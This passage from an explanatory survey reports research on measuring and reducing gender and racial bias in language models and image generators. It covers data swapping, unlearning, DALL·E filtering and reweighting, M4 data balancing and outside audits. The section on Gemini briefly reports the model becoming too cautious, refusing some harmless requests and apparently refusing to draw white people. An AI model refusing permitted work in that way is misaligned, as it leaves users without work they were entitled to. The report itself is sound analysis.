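where M is how often the model chooses "him" for the stereotypically male jobs and F is how often it does so for the stereotypically female ones. A model that always answers "her" has M and F equal to zero, so it gets 0.5, the score for no bias. The test therefore measures association bias and misses representation bias, which this training could easily have created.

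But the largest model scored below 0.5, so it must have chosen "him" more often for stereotypically female jobs than for male ones. A general preference for "her" can't explain that. This may be because the changed sentences had been about men, so they mostly taught the model new links between women and the jobs men do.

The retraining gives strong causal evidence. Each altered model was identical to its original until the snapshot, and both then saw the same passages in the same order. Only the pronouns differed, so the swap almost certainly caused the change in scores. Two separate corpora would differ in many other ways. Even Chan and colleagues, who evened out how often countries appeared, also changed the subject matter of the text.

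But the experiment shows only the effect of changing the end of pretraining. The developers recommend the altered 70-million-parameter model only for studying the influence of pronouns, according to Hugging Face's *pythia intervention 70m deduped*.

Another option is to stop training sooner. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* found that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model became more confident in predicting "male" than "female" as training went on. Stopping early could have improved its fairness score by 92.5% while lowering its accuracy on LAMBADA by 1.7%. But Hooker warns that stopping early can also reduce accuracy on small groups.

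### Letting a larger model write the copies

Fine-tuning on swapped sentences can damage a model's language, because many of the copies are unnatural. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, tried to prevent this with a method they call Context-CDA:

1. A program swaps the gendered words in a collection of news commentary.
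2. A larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrites each swapped sentence with more context.
3. The smaller model that needs correcting is used to measure how uncertain each new sentence is. The measure groups several rephrasings by meaning, and uncertainty is high when the meanings vary.
4. The team discards the 30% of sentences with the highest uncertainty and fine-tunes the smaller model on the rest.

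The team tested five models and used a wider range of methods to compare two of them, BERT and GPT-2. BERT is an older Google model that fills in missing words. The table shows the gender results.

| Model | StereoSet stereotype score | StereoSet language score | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncorrected | 60.0 | 79.9 | 58.0 |
| BERT, plain swapping | 58.6 | 68.4 | 55.0 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 | 53.4 |
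| GPT-2, uncorrected | 63.2 | 77.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-2, plain swapping | 57.3 | 69.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.1 | 75.3 | 50.8 |

Context-CDA's main advantage over plain swapping was in the language score, which it lowered by 1 point for BERT and 2 for GPT-2, compared with about 11 and 8 for plain swapping. Its stereotype scores were only about a point better.

The differences on CrowS-Pairs are too small to mean much. Its gender section has 262 pairs, so BERT's scores with the two methods differ by four pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, a model with no preference would score between 44 and 56 about 95% of the time. Parihar and colleagues say that Context-CDA beat plain swapping on all these bias measures, but on CrowS-Pairs GPT-2 scored slightly closer to 50 with plain swapping.

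The team also chose the 30% cut-off because it worked best on these same benchmarks, which may inflate the results. The rewriting itself could introduce new stereotypes. For example, Llama might mention children when asked to add context to a sentence about a female engineer, but not a male one.

### Other languages and other groups

Correcting a multilingual model in English can make its scores worse in other languages. In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) further trained a multilingual version of BERT on English Wikipedia text with swapped words for gender, race and religion. They tested it on translated CrowS-Pairs sentences and measured how far its scores were from 50.

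| Test language | Distance from 50 before | Distance from 50 after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6.1 | 13.4 |
| French | 11.1 | 12.6 |
| German | 9.3 | 10.8 |
| Dutch | 17.7 | 16.8 |

The biggest increase was in English, the language of the correction. Reusens and colleagues attribute much of the problem to overcorrection, in which a model starts to prefer anti-stereotypical sentences. But some scores moved further towards the stereotype, with the English score for religion rising from 60 to 75 and the French score for gender from 51 to 60. The scores are also noisy because they come from samples of only 40 sentence pairs.

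A later study, *Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025), got better results by giving another multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, similar training on English text. The model's bias score fell by 12.7% in English and by 4% to 6% in Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian.

The two studies used different measures as well as different models. Reusens and colleagues counted how often the model preferred the stereotypical sentence, while Zhou and Lu measured the size of the differences in probability. If training turned three strong preferences for stereotypes into four weak ones, the first measure would get worse and the second could improve.

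Race and religion are harder to swap than gender because their terms have no single opposite. Both teams rotated words in sets of three, such as "Jewish", "Christian" and "Muslim". This leaves out every other religion and can produce sentences in which people go to church for Ramadan. "Black" is also a colour, so a program that doesn't check for this could change "black coffee" to "Asian coffee". With disability, writers rarely mention that someone isn't disabled, so there are few words to swap in the other direction.

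Swapping words to cover every combination of groups multiplies the data. With two genders, three racial groups and three religions, a sentence that mentions gender, race and religion needs 18 versions. Dropping examples until groups are equal has the opposite problem of leaving too few.

In *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) balanced men and women in each job this way when fine-tuning models to guess people's jobs from short biographies. The average gender gap in the models' predictions fell from 0.42 to 0.13. However, their full dataset contains only about 150 male paralegals, so dividing them evenly among five racial groups would leave about 30 in each.

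### Unlearning a stereotype

Developers can also try to remove a bias from a finished model. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to make stereotypical sentences less likely and anti-stereotypical ones more likely. A penalty kept the models' predictions for unrelated text close to those of the original models. If the score for one kind of bias fell below 50, the researchers swapped the two sets of sentences to avoid overcorrecting.

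They compared this method, BiasUnlearn, with BiasEdit, a model-editing method that makes targeted changes to a model's parameters. They also tested a version of counterfactual data augmentation that trained on StereoSet's anti-stereotypical sentences instead of using a word list. These are the results for GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. The StereoSet scores cover all four of the dataset's domains.

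| Method | StereoSet stereotype score | StereoSet language score | CrowS-Pairs: gender | CrowS-Pairs: race | CrowS-Pairs: religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 92.2 | 59.2 | 62.4 | 72.4 |
| Anti-stereotypical sentences | 54.3 | 95.2 | 59.5 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
| BiasEdit | 53.9 | 89.6 | 56.1 | 52.7 | 54.7 |
| BiasUnlearn | 50.8 | 92.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 |

BiasUnlearn came closest to 50 on StereoSet and barely changed the language score. Editing lowered the language score more in bigger models. BiasEdit lowered it by about 14 points in one of the two larger models and 26 in the other.

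BiasUnlearn also appears to do better than Context-CDA on StereoSet's gender questions, but it had the advantage of training on other sentences from StereoSet, while Context-CDA trained on news commentary. BiasUnlearn lowered GPT-2 Medium's score from 65.6 to 52.4, and Context-CDA lowered the smaller GPT-2's from 63.2 to 56.1.

CrowS-Pairs is a fairer test because none of the methods in the table trained on it. BiasUnlearn still did well on it, while training on anti-stereotypical sentences barely changed the gender score. But for Llama 3 8B, the same training moved that score from 60.3 to 40.1, about as far from 50 in the other direction. A correction that works on one set of sentences may fail or overshoot on another.

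Liu and colleagues also copied the changes they had made to the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B into the post-trained versions. Mistral's stereotype score fell from 65.2 to 53.6, and Llama's from 66.0 to 50.8. Liu and colleagues conclude that the bias had become fixed during pretraining, which agrees with the evidence from Yahia and colleagues that stereotypes form early. The result shows that the base and post-trained versions of a model share much of the bias, but post-training may still add some.

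### When the test set changes the answer

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, showed that the make-up of a test set can reverse a conclusion about bias. They trained a model to guess people's jobs from biographies, then tested it both on the original data, in which more than 90% of the nurses are women, and on versions with equal numbers of men and women in each job.

One measure was precision, which for nurses is the share of people the model labels as nurses who are nurses. On the original data, the gender gap in precision had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of women in each job. Balancing the data changed the correlation to −0.80 when done by repeating examples and −0.89 when done by dropping them.

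For example, suppose a model recognises 90% of nurses of either sex, but wrongly labels 2% of other women and 0.5% of other men as nurses. The test includes 10,000 women and 10,000 men with other jobs.

| Nurses in the test | Precision for women | Precision for men |
|---|---|---|
| 900 women, 100 men | 810 of 1,010 (80%) | 90 of 140 (64%) |
| 100 women, 100 men | 90 of 290 (31%) | 90 of 140 (64%) |

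The same model's "nurse" label is more reliable for women in the first test and for men in the second. Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets, which make it easier to see what the model has learned. But an employer who used the model on the original mix of people would get the first result. The model recognises 90% of nurses in both tests. In the real experiment, the gender gaps in that measure also barely changed.

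StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs have a different weakness, because their scores count how often a model prefers the stereotype but not how strongly. A model that strongly favours the stereotype in half the pairs and strongly opposes it in the other half scores a perfect 50. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that the sentences are also short and isolated, so they reveal little about bias in longer texts.

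Benchmarks made only of stereotypes can miss biases that don't depend on a stereotype. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) found that 28 models treated male and female pronouns about equally in only about 9% to 41% of sentences with no other gender-linked words. Swapping pronouns throughout the pretraining text might make models more even-handed in such sentences, but these benchmarks wouldn't show whether it did.

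A lower score is good evidence that a correction changed a model's preferences on sentences like those in the test, but much weaker evidence about how the model behaves in use. Parihar and colleagues also measured gender gaps in three practical tasks, including guessing jobs from biographies. Context-CDA did better than plain swapping on one of the three tasks for BERT and on none for GPT-2.

The harm also depends on the task. If a writing assistant always calls nurses "she", the harm is representational, and a test of pronouns comes close to measuring it. If a hiring tool passes over qualified women, the harm is allocative. Measuring it requires comparing the shares of qualified women and qualified men that the tool selects.

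## Filtering and reweighting the images behind DALL·E 2

Developers sometimes have to correct a skew they introduced themselves. Before training the image generator DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, OpenAI removed violent and sexual ones. The company reported in 2022 that this filtering could make a generator produce fewer images of women.

### How a safety filter removed women

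The filters were classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. OpenAI set them to catch nearly every violent or sexual picture, even if they also discarded many harmless ones, because teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget something it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures didn't break any rule.

To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on all the images and the other on the filtered set. When prompted with "a ceo", the first generated more men than women, and the second generated almost only men. Since only the data differed, this is good evidence that filtering increased the skew, although OpenAI didn't publish counts of the images.

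The company suspected two causes. Even if men and women appeared equally often in the original data, more of the pictures of women might be sexualised, and an accurate filter would still remove more of them. The classifiers might also wrongly flag harmless pictures of women, a bias that better classifiers would fix.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, the share of "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%, which seems too little to make nearly every CEO a man. The filters may have affected some subjects much more than others, or the model may have exaggerated a small change, but counts of single words can't distinguish these explanations.

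### Weights that undo the filter

OpenAI corrected for this by reweighting the images that remained after filtering. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and filters remove 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so cats make up two thirds of what is left. Doubling the training penalty for errors on each dog picture has the same effect as showing the model each one twice, which restores the balance.

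Real pictures don't come sorted into two groups, so OpenAI trained another classifier to find the affected ones. It learned from equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered sets, and estimated the probability that a given picture came from the unfiltered set. Each picture's weight was

P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture).

If the first probability is 0.8, the second is 0.2 and the weight is 4. Pictures of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered set as in the filtered one. For the cats and dogs, the formula works out like this:

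| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Share before filtering | 50% | 50% |
| Share after filtering | 67% | 33% |
| P(unfiltered) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Share after weighting | 50% | 50% |

A dog still counts twice as much as a cat.

The classifier has to be fairly weak for this to work. A very powerful one could learn the filter's exact rule and recognise which pictures would pass. In the example, 37.5% of pictures pass, so each one that passes, cat or dog, is 1/0.375 times as common in the filtered set as in the unfiltered one. They would all get the same weight of 0.375, and nothing would change. A weaker classifier can detect only that a picture shows a dog and that dogs have become rarer. OpenAI therefore used a simple linear formula on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

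In the reweighted training data, "woman" was only 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data, and "man" was 1% more frequent. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the new weights and found that its output was much closer to the unfiltered model's on the examples it had checked, but gave no numbers for the generated images.

The target distribution was the original dataset, so even a perfect correction would produce a model that draws more male CEOs than female ones. OpenAI says it was trying to remove only the bias that filtering had added. Correcting the original skew requires a separate target, as in M4. Reweighting also can't restore lost variety. If a filter removes nearly every picture of women swimming, the few that remain will count for more but won't be any more varied.

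### When near-duplicates disappear

OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, because earlier versions of the model sometimes reproduced training pictures exactly. Those pictures usually had many close copies in the data, such as the same drawing of a clock showing different times. OpenAI grouped pictures that looked alike and kept one from each group, which removed almost a quarter of the dataset. In a test with 50,000 prompts, the model trained on the remaining pictures never reproduced a training picture, and people slightly preferred its images.

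After deduplication, a picture that appeared 50 times in the training data appears once. This might reduce skew if websites mostly copy pictures of people who are already over-represented. But it might increase skew if the software more often mistakes distinct pictures of a smaller group for copies and removes them. OpenAI didn't report how deduplication affected different groups.

Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FairDeDup* with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. They used an existing method, SemDeDup, to remove half of the pictures, including different photographs of nearly the same scene. They then trained CLIP-style models on the full and reduced sets and tested how well each recognised 52 categories of people. Each gap below is the percentage-point difference between two groups in the share of people recognised correctly.

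| Gap | All pictures | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average category | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender, worst category | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Skin tone, average category | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Skin tone, worst category | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average category | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and younger, worst category | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |

Ordinary deduplication widened the gender gaps, had mixed effects on skin tone, and narrowed these age gaps. Accuracy on a standard object-recognition test fell only from 89.9% to 89.7%, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the side effects.

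FairDeDup, Slyman and colleagues' own method, changes which picture is kept from each set of near-duplicates. They wrote 110 descriptions of people that combine traits such as age, gender and skin tone. From each set, the program keeps the picture that best matches whichever description is least represented so far. It does this separately within each cluster of similar pictures, so that it can't make up for a shortage of female doctors by keeping more female nurses. But this also means it can't balance male and female dancers if they fall into different clusters.

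The paper gives results for one model per dataset, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. CLIP-style models also don't generate images, so a gap in recognition doesn't show how often an image generator trained on the same data would depict women.

### Looser filters and rewritten prompts

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and relied more on narrow ones for material such as graphic sexual content. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. OpenAI didn't publish a before-and-after comparison.

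OpenAI has also corrected images without changing the training data. In 2022, it began adjusting how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter", so that the images would reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were then 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. This measures visible variety, and the images could still have been far from the proportions in the world's population.

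With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrites vague prompts before sending them to the image generator. When early testers generated pictures of people, most showed young white women, so OpenAI told ChatGPT to describe people more diversely. For example, ChatGPT might add an ethnicity and gender to a request for a picture of a veterinarian. Rewriting prompts is much cheaper than retraining the model, but early versions of the method sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to things that weren't human.

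### Gemini's Vikings and Nazi soldiers

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that could generate pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were complaining about images of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and about apparent refusals to draw white people (Gizmodo, *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery*, 2024). On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

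The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users are all over the world and someone who asks for football players may want to see more than one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said Google hadn't wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group, but he didn't say whether the tuning had changed the model itself or only its instructions.

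A varied group is a reasonable response to "football players", but "German soldiers in 1943" implies a lot about who should appear. Using the same demographic target for both prompts will be wrong for at least one of them. The mistake can also be a representational harm, since a picture of a Black Nazi soldier shows a member of a group the Nazis persecuted as one of the persecutors.

OpenAI's reweighting would be less likely to cause this kind of error because it keeps each caption with its picture, so a model still learns what Vikings look like from pictures of Vikings. But for the same reason, it still learns what CEOs look like from pictures that mostly show men.

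In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much prompting for diversity reduces historical accuracy. They collected 756 groups of participants in real events, recorded each group's likely race or gender according to Wikipedia, and asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to draw them. When the prompt included a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups", DALL·E 3's accuracy about which racial groups were present fell from 64.9% to 56.6%.

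Even without the phrase, DALL·E 3's images showed on average 1.3 more racial groups than the historical record, out of a possible seven, and adding the phrase raised the excess to 2.0. Some of these extra groups may be errors by the software that classified the faces.

The team then had a language model look up the event on Wikipedia and add what it found to the prompt. With the request for diversity still in place, accuracy rose to 68.6% and the excess fell to about one group. So developers can ask for variety and still respect the context, but this adds a step before each image.

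OpenAI now tests for such errors by using prompts with a predictable answer, such as "the founding fathers", and checking whether the people in the image match it. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), DALL·E 3 scores 92% and its successor, 4o image generation, scores 97%.

### What newer generators draw

The same document shows that the original problem persisted. For prompts about one person, such as "a doctor", 4o image generation drew men 79% of the time, compared with 86% for DALL·E 3. It drew white people 67% of the time, compared with 90% for DALL·E 3.

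OpenAI also measured how much gender varied within each prompt, using entropy, which is 0 if a prompt always produces the same gender and 1 if it produces both equally. If every prompt had produced 79% men, the average entropy would have been 0.74, but it was 0.27. In 54% of cases, all 20 attempts at the same prompt produced the same gender. Much of the skew was therefore an association bias, with some prompts nearly always producing men and others women.

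OpenAI's more recent *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) don't include tests of how often different groups appear, so the public has to rely on outside audits.

For one of these, Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, using four prompts that mean nearly the same thing. Software classified 96% of the people as white. The results for gender depended on the model and the wording:

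| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

An auditor who tried only "someone" would conclude that OpenAI's model favours women. The software classified no one in the Google model's 1,600 images as Black or Asian, two years after Google apologised for the opposite error. Balestri used the developers' interface, so the results may differ from what people see in the Gemini app.

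Newer versions of an image model aren't always more balanced. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 jobs with four versions of Stable Diffusion. The share of men was 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for SD 3 Medium. They made every image at 512 by 512 pixels, half the width and height SDXL was designed for, which may have affected SDXL's result.

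Averaged across these 20 jobs, women make up about half of the US workforce, so the overall gap is about the same whether the target is an equal share or the workforce share. The choice of target matters a lot for individual jobs. Women were 3% to 4% of the generated engineers, at least 46 points below an equal share but 12 or 13 points below their share of the workforce. They were 31% of the hair stylists SDXL generated, 19 points below an equal share and 61 points below their share of the workforce.

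Audits of the same model can also produce different results. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared images with Finnish employment figures and found that, for jobs that men and women do about equally, DALL·E 3 drew women only 3.2% of the time, compared with 48.4% for Ideogram, another generator. But in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Raza, Powers and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 for CEOs and software engineers, and women made up 70% of the CEOs and 60% of the engineers. Different prompts, or ChatGPT's rewriting of them, may explain the discrepancy.

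Raza and colleagues also tested prompts that asked for diversity. The share of women among software engineers drawn by Google's Imagen 4 rose from 0% to 90%, and CEOs drawn by xAI's Grok-2 went from all men to all women. Each figure comes from about ten images, but chance is unlikely to explain changes this large. A generator that makes each picture separately has no record of the others, so it may respond to every request for diversity with the same kind of person.

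Even if a generator showed every group equally often, it could still portray some more favorably than others. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 generators for people of 14 racial, ethnic or national groups without mentioning their looks. For all 23 generators with enough rated images, human raters found the generated faces more attractive than photographs of real people. On one automated measure of attractiveness, white faces scored 0.61 standard deviations above Black faces in the generated images but only 0.23 in photographs, so the measure's own bias can't explain the whole gap in the generated images.

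Filtering could contribute here too. Alvero and colleagues cite research showing that the software that developers use to select attractive training images rates pictures of some groups higher than others. But the generators differ in many other ways, and the audit can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of later tuning.

The same team ran a hiring experiment with 570 people. Participants who had seen AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness rated real candidates as less trustworthy and less hireable, and advanced fewer of them to an interview. Retouched photographs didn't have this effect. Losing an interview is an allocative harm to the candidate. Ordinary generated faces may have a smaller effect, since the researchers had picked especially attractive ones.

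## Balancing gender and occupation in image–text data

OpenAI's reweighting restored the mix of images that DALL·E 2's training data had before filtering, including its original skew. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove that kind of skew. They trained more than 150 models to test whether a model still associates men and women with different jobs after its training data has been balanced.

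The models were versions of CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. One neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another turns the caption into a list of the same length. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the score. Training raises the scores of pictures and captions that appeared together online and lowers those of mismatched pairs.

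A trained model can sort pictures by comparing them with captions such as "a nurse" and "a pilot", or search a collection for the picture that best matches a caption. An image search that returned only women for "nurse" would cause representational harm. Developers also build CLIP-style models into captioning programs, object detectors and medical software, which may inherit the same gender associations.

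### How M4 chooses what to keep

The team's algorithm, M4 (short for Multi-Modal Moment Matching), gives each picture and its caption a weight, q. In these experiments q is the chance of keeping the pair, so M4 balances the data by subsampling. The weights should meet two conditions:

|E[q(sₖ − πₖ)]| ≤ ε_R for every group k

|E[q(sₖ − πₖ)yᵣ]| ≤ ε_D for every group k and occupation r

Here sₖ is 1 if the pair involves group k and 0 otherwise, πₖ is the group's target share, and yᵣ is 1 if the pair involves occupation r and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the whole dataset, and the two ε's are small tolerances. The first condition keeps each group's share of the remaining data close to its target, and the second does the same within each occupation. If women make up half of all people and half of all nurses, knowing that someone is a nurse doesn't help predict their gender.

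Take 1,000 pictures of working people and a target of half men and half women:

| | Before | Chance of keeping | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male nurses | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Female nurses | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| Men in other jobs | 580 | 55% | 320 |
| Women in other jobs | 320 | 100% | 320 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68% | 680 |

Before balancing, 3% of the men and 20% of the women are nurses; afterwards, 6% of each are. For women, the average in the first condition rises from −0.1 to 0, and the average in the second, for nurses, falls from 0.03 to 0.

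This example loses almost a third of its pictures. The real dataset lost only about 10%, probably because many web pictures show no people. In one illustration, the team set the targets at 12% men and 12% women.

With many groups and occupations, there may be no set of weights that meets every condition. M4 therefore penalizes violations and looks for weights that minimize them while staying close to the average rate at which pairs are kept. It updates its settings one example at a time, which makes it practical for billions of pairs.

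M4 gives each group the same target in every job, so it can't match the real workforce job by job. Because the second average covers the whole dataset, a fixed tolerance is looser for rare jobs. If nurses appear in 1% of the pairs and all of them are women, the average is only 0.005 before any balancing.

M4 also needs gender and occupation labels for each image–text pair. Software guessed these from the picture and, separately, from the caption. Merging the two sets of guesses can hide a link between a group and an occupation, as the paper shows with eight made-up pairs. When a guess from either source counts, half of the people in the group have the occupation, and so do half of those outside it. When only the pictures count, half of the group have it and nobody else does. M4 therefore removes the links between gender and occupation for every combination of picture and caption labels.

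### Computers, briefcases and other proxies

Balancing gender within each job may not be enough if other things in the images still correlate with gender. For example, a cockpit resembles other machinery, which may appear more often with men elsewhere in the data. A model could then associate pilots with men even if half the pilots in its training data were women.

The team used a language model to list 42 objects and activities that might connect gender with jobs, including "computer", "briefcase", "scrubs" and "toothbrush". They trained some models on data that balanced only gender and occupation, and others on data that also removed the links between gender and these proxies.

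A list like this is probably incomplete. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues warn that balancing only some of the proxies may not weaken the link between gender and a model's predictions, and can even strengthen it.

### When the balanced data comes

To measure representation bias, the team compared how well a model matched "man" and "woman" to 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection that mostly shows things other than people. Without any evidence of gender, the two words should match equally well on average. Training on more of the original data barely reduced the gap between them, but balancing the data reduced it more, and balancing the proxies as well reduced it further.

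The tests for association bias used three collections of pictures of people and compared how strongly the models linked each occupation with men and with women. Balancing helped here too, but adding the proxies made the results worse, probably because M4 couldn't meet all the conditions at once and the 42 proxies competed with the occupations.

The timing of the balanced data also affected the two biases differently. The researchers trained some models on a billion pairs, switching between original and balanced data after 10% or 90% of the training. Representation bias depended heavily on which data came last, even if only for the final 10%. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came first or last.

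One possible explanation is that a general preference for "man" is a single tendency that a little training can shift, while associations are many separate links that each come up only occasionally. Whatever the cause, fine-tuning a finished model on balanced data should work well for representation bias and less well for association bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

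This may still be consistent with the Pythia experiment, in which a late change to the training text was enough to shift gender associations. That experiment swapped nearly every masculine pronoun, which is a much stronger change than balancing and could have a large effect in a short time.

A model could also avoid gender bias by failing to distinguish men from women, but then it couldn't tell "father" from "mother". The team found no statistically significant change in how well the models recognised gender.

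### Better at objects, worse at people

Balancing improved the models' average accuracy at classifying pictures but made them worse at retrieval, finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. Retrieval got worse because M4's subsampling mostly drops pairs that involve people. After balancing, software detected about 25% fewer adults in the pictures. Few classification tests involve people, but about 40% of the pictures in COCO, a standard retrieval test, have captions that mention them.

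To check this explanation, the team randomly dropped pairs involving people, without balancing anything. Classification again improved and retrieval again got worse. They also kept these pairs but replaced words such as "female" and "gentlemen" with "person" and "people", which reduced the side effect.

The trade-off disappeared in a later experiment with SigLIP, a CLIP-style model with a different training formula. The team first discarded pairs whose captions fitted their pictures poorly, then trained one model with balancing (including the proxies) and one without. To measure association bias, they showed each model a random picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given job. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often each model chose the man and the woman for the most skewed job.

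| Test pictures | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time and the other 31%. After balancing, the split was still 65% to 35%. The gaps shrank by 12% to 28%, so most of the bias in the most biased job remained. Balancing without the proxies might have reduced the bias more, since the proxies had made association bias worse in the earlier models.

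Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the model ranked the right COCO caption in its top five 87.1% of the time, up from 86.0%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues credit the cleaner data and the newer type of model. But this experiment also used ten times as many training examples, so it doesn't show which change caused the gains.

Google DeepMind later used the same balancing method in a family of publicly released models. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes these models, which have image encoders with up to a billion parameters and were trained on 40 billion examples. An older SigLIP model matched random objects with men rather than women about 85.5% of the time, compared with about 57.3% for a SigLIP 2 model of the same size.

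That is a large improvement in representation bias, but balancing may not account for all of it. SigLIP 2's training also added captioning, more languages and several other changes. Tschannen and colleagues give no figures for association bias, which had been harder to reduce.

### How much of the bias comes from direct links?

M4 can remove only the links that someone has thought to measure. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues tested how well direct links in training data predict a model's bias. They used software to label the apparent gender of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, the collection of web pictures that Slyman and colleagues also used. It labelled about 42% as men, 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed.

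For 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the team found every caption containing the word and calculated the share of women in the matching pictures. They compared this share with how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M linked the word with women. The correlations were between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on the test pictures. For Stable Diffusion, which was trained on similar data, the correlation was 0.80.

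Squaring these correlations gives roughly 0.6 to 0.7, and Girrbach and colleagues conclude that direct links predict 60% to 70% of the gender bias. This is strong evidence that the make-up of the data matters, but balancing the data would not necessarily remove that much of the bias. The squared correlation measures how well the data predict which words lean towards men or women, not how far they lean. A model that exaggerated every link by the same factor would still produce a perfect correlation.

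The rest of the variation may come from indirect links. If "captain" often appears near "ship", and "ship" often appears with men, a model could associate captains with men even without a direct link. Amplification during training may also explain some of the variation.

Balancing gender and jobs also leaves other associations in place. In LAION-400M, people labelled Middle Eastern appeared in pictures with crime-related captions about three times as often as expected from their overall share. The team couldn't reach a conclusion about how racial bias passes from data to models, because too few pictures in the social categories showed people who weren't white.

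### Why bias survives balancing

In an older experiment, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, 2018) found that balancing could leave amplification almost unchanged. They trained models to recognise objects in COCO and activities in imSitu, two image datasets, then balanced the data so that each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women.

Their main measure was leakage, or how accurately a second program can predict a person's gender without the picture. For dataset leakage, the program uses only the correct labels, such as "plate" or "cooking". For model leakage, it uses the model's predictions. A score of 50% is no better than chance. Because a model's mistakes could hide gender, the researchers added random errors to the correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. Amplification is the model's leakage minus the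 leakage from these altered labels.

| | Labels with random errors | Model's predictions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

In the balanced data, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the models' predictions still revealed something about it. Wang and colleagues suggest that models pick up on unlabelled features. For example, a dataset might show equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children might often appear in the cooking pictures and also appear more often with women. A model that uses children as a clue would then label women as cooking too often.

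Balancing reduced total leakage in COCO from 70.5% to 63.2%. The measure probably overstates amplification, because the guessing program received the model's exact scores for each label but only yes-or-no versions of the correct labels, and exact scores carry more information.

Balancing COCO did much more harm than balancing the data in the web-scale experiments. It left only 6,156 of COCO's 22,826 training pictures, and the model's average precision, a measure of how well it recognised objects, fell from 58.2 to 48.2.

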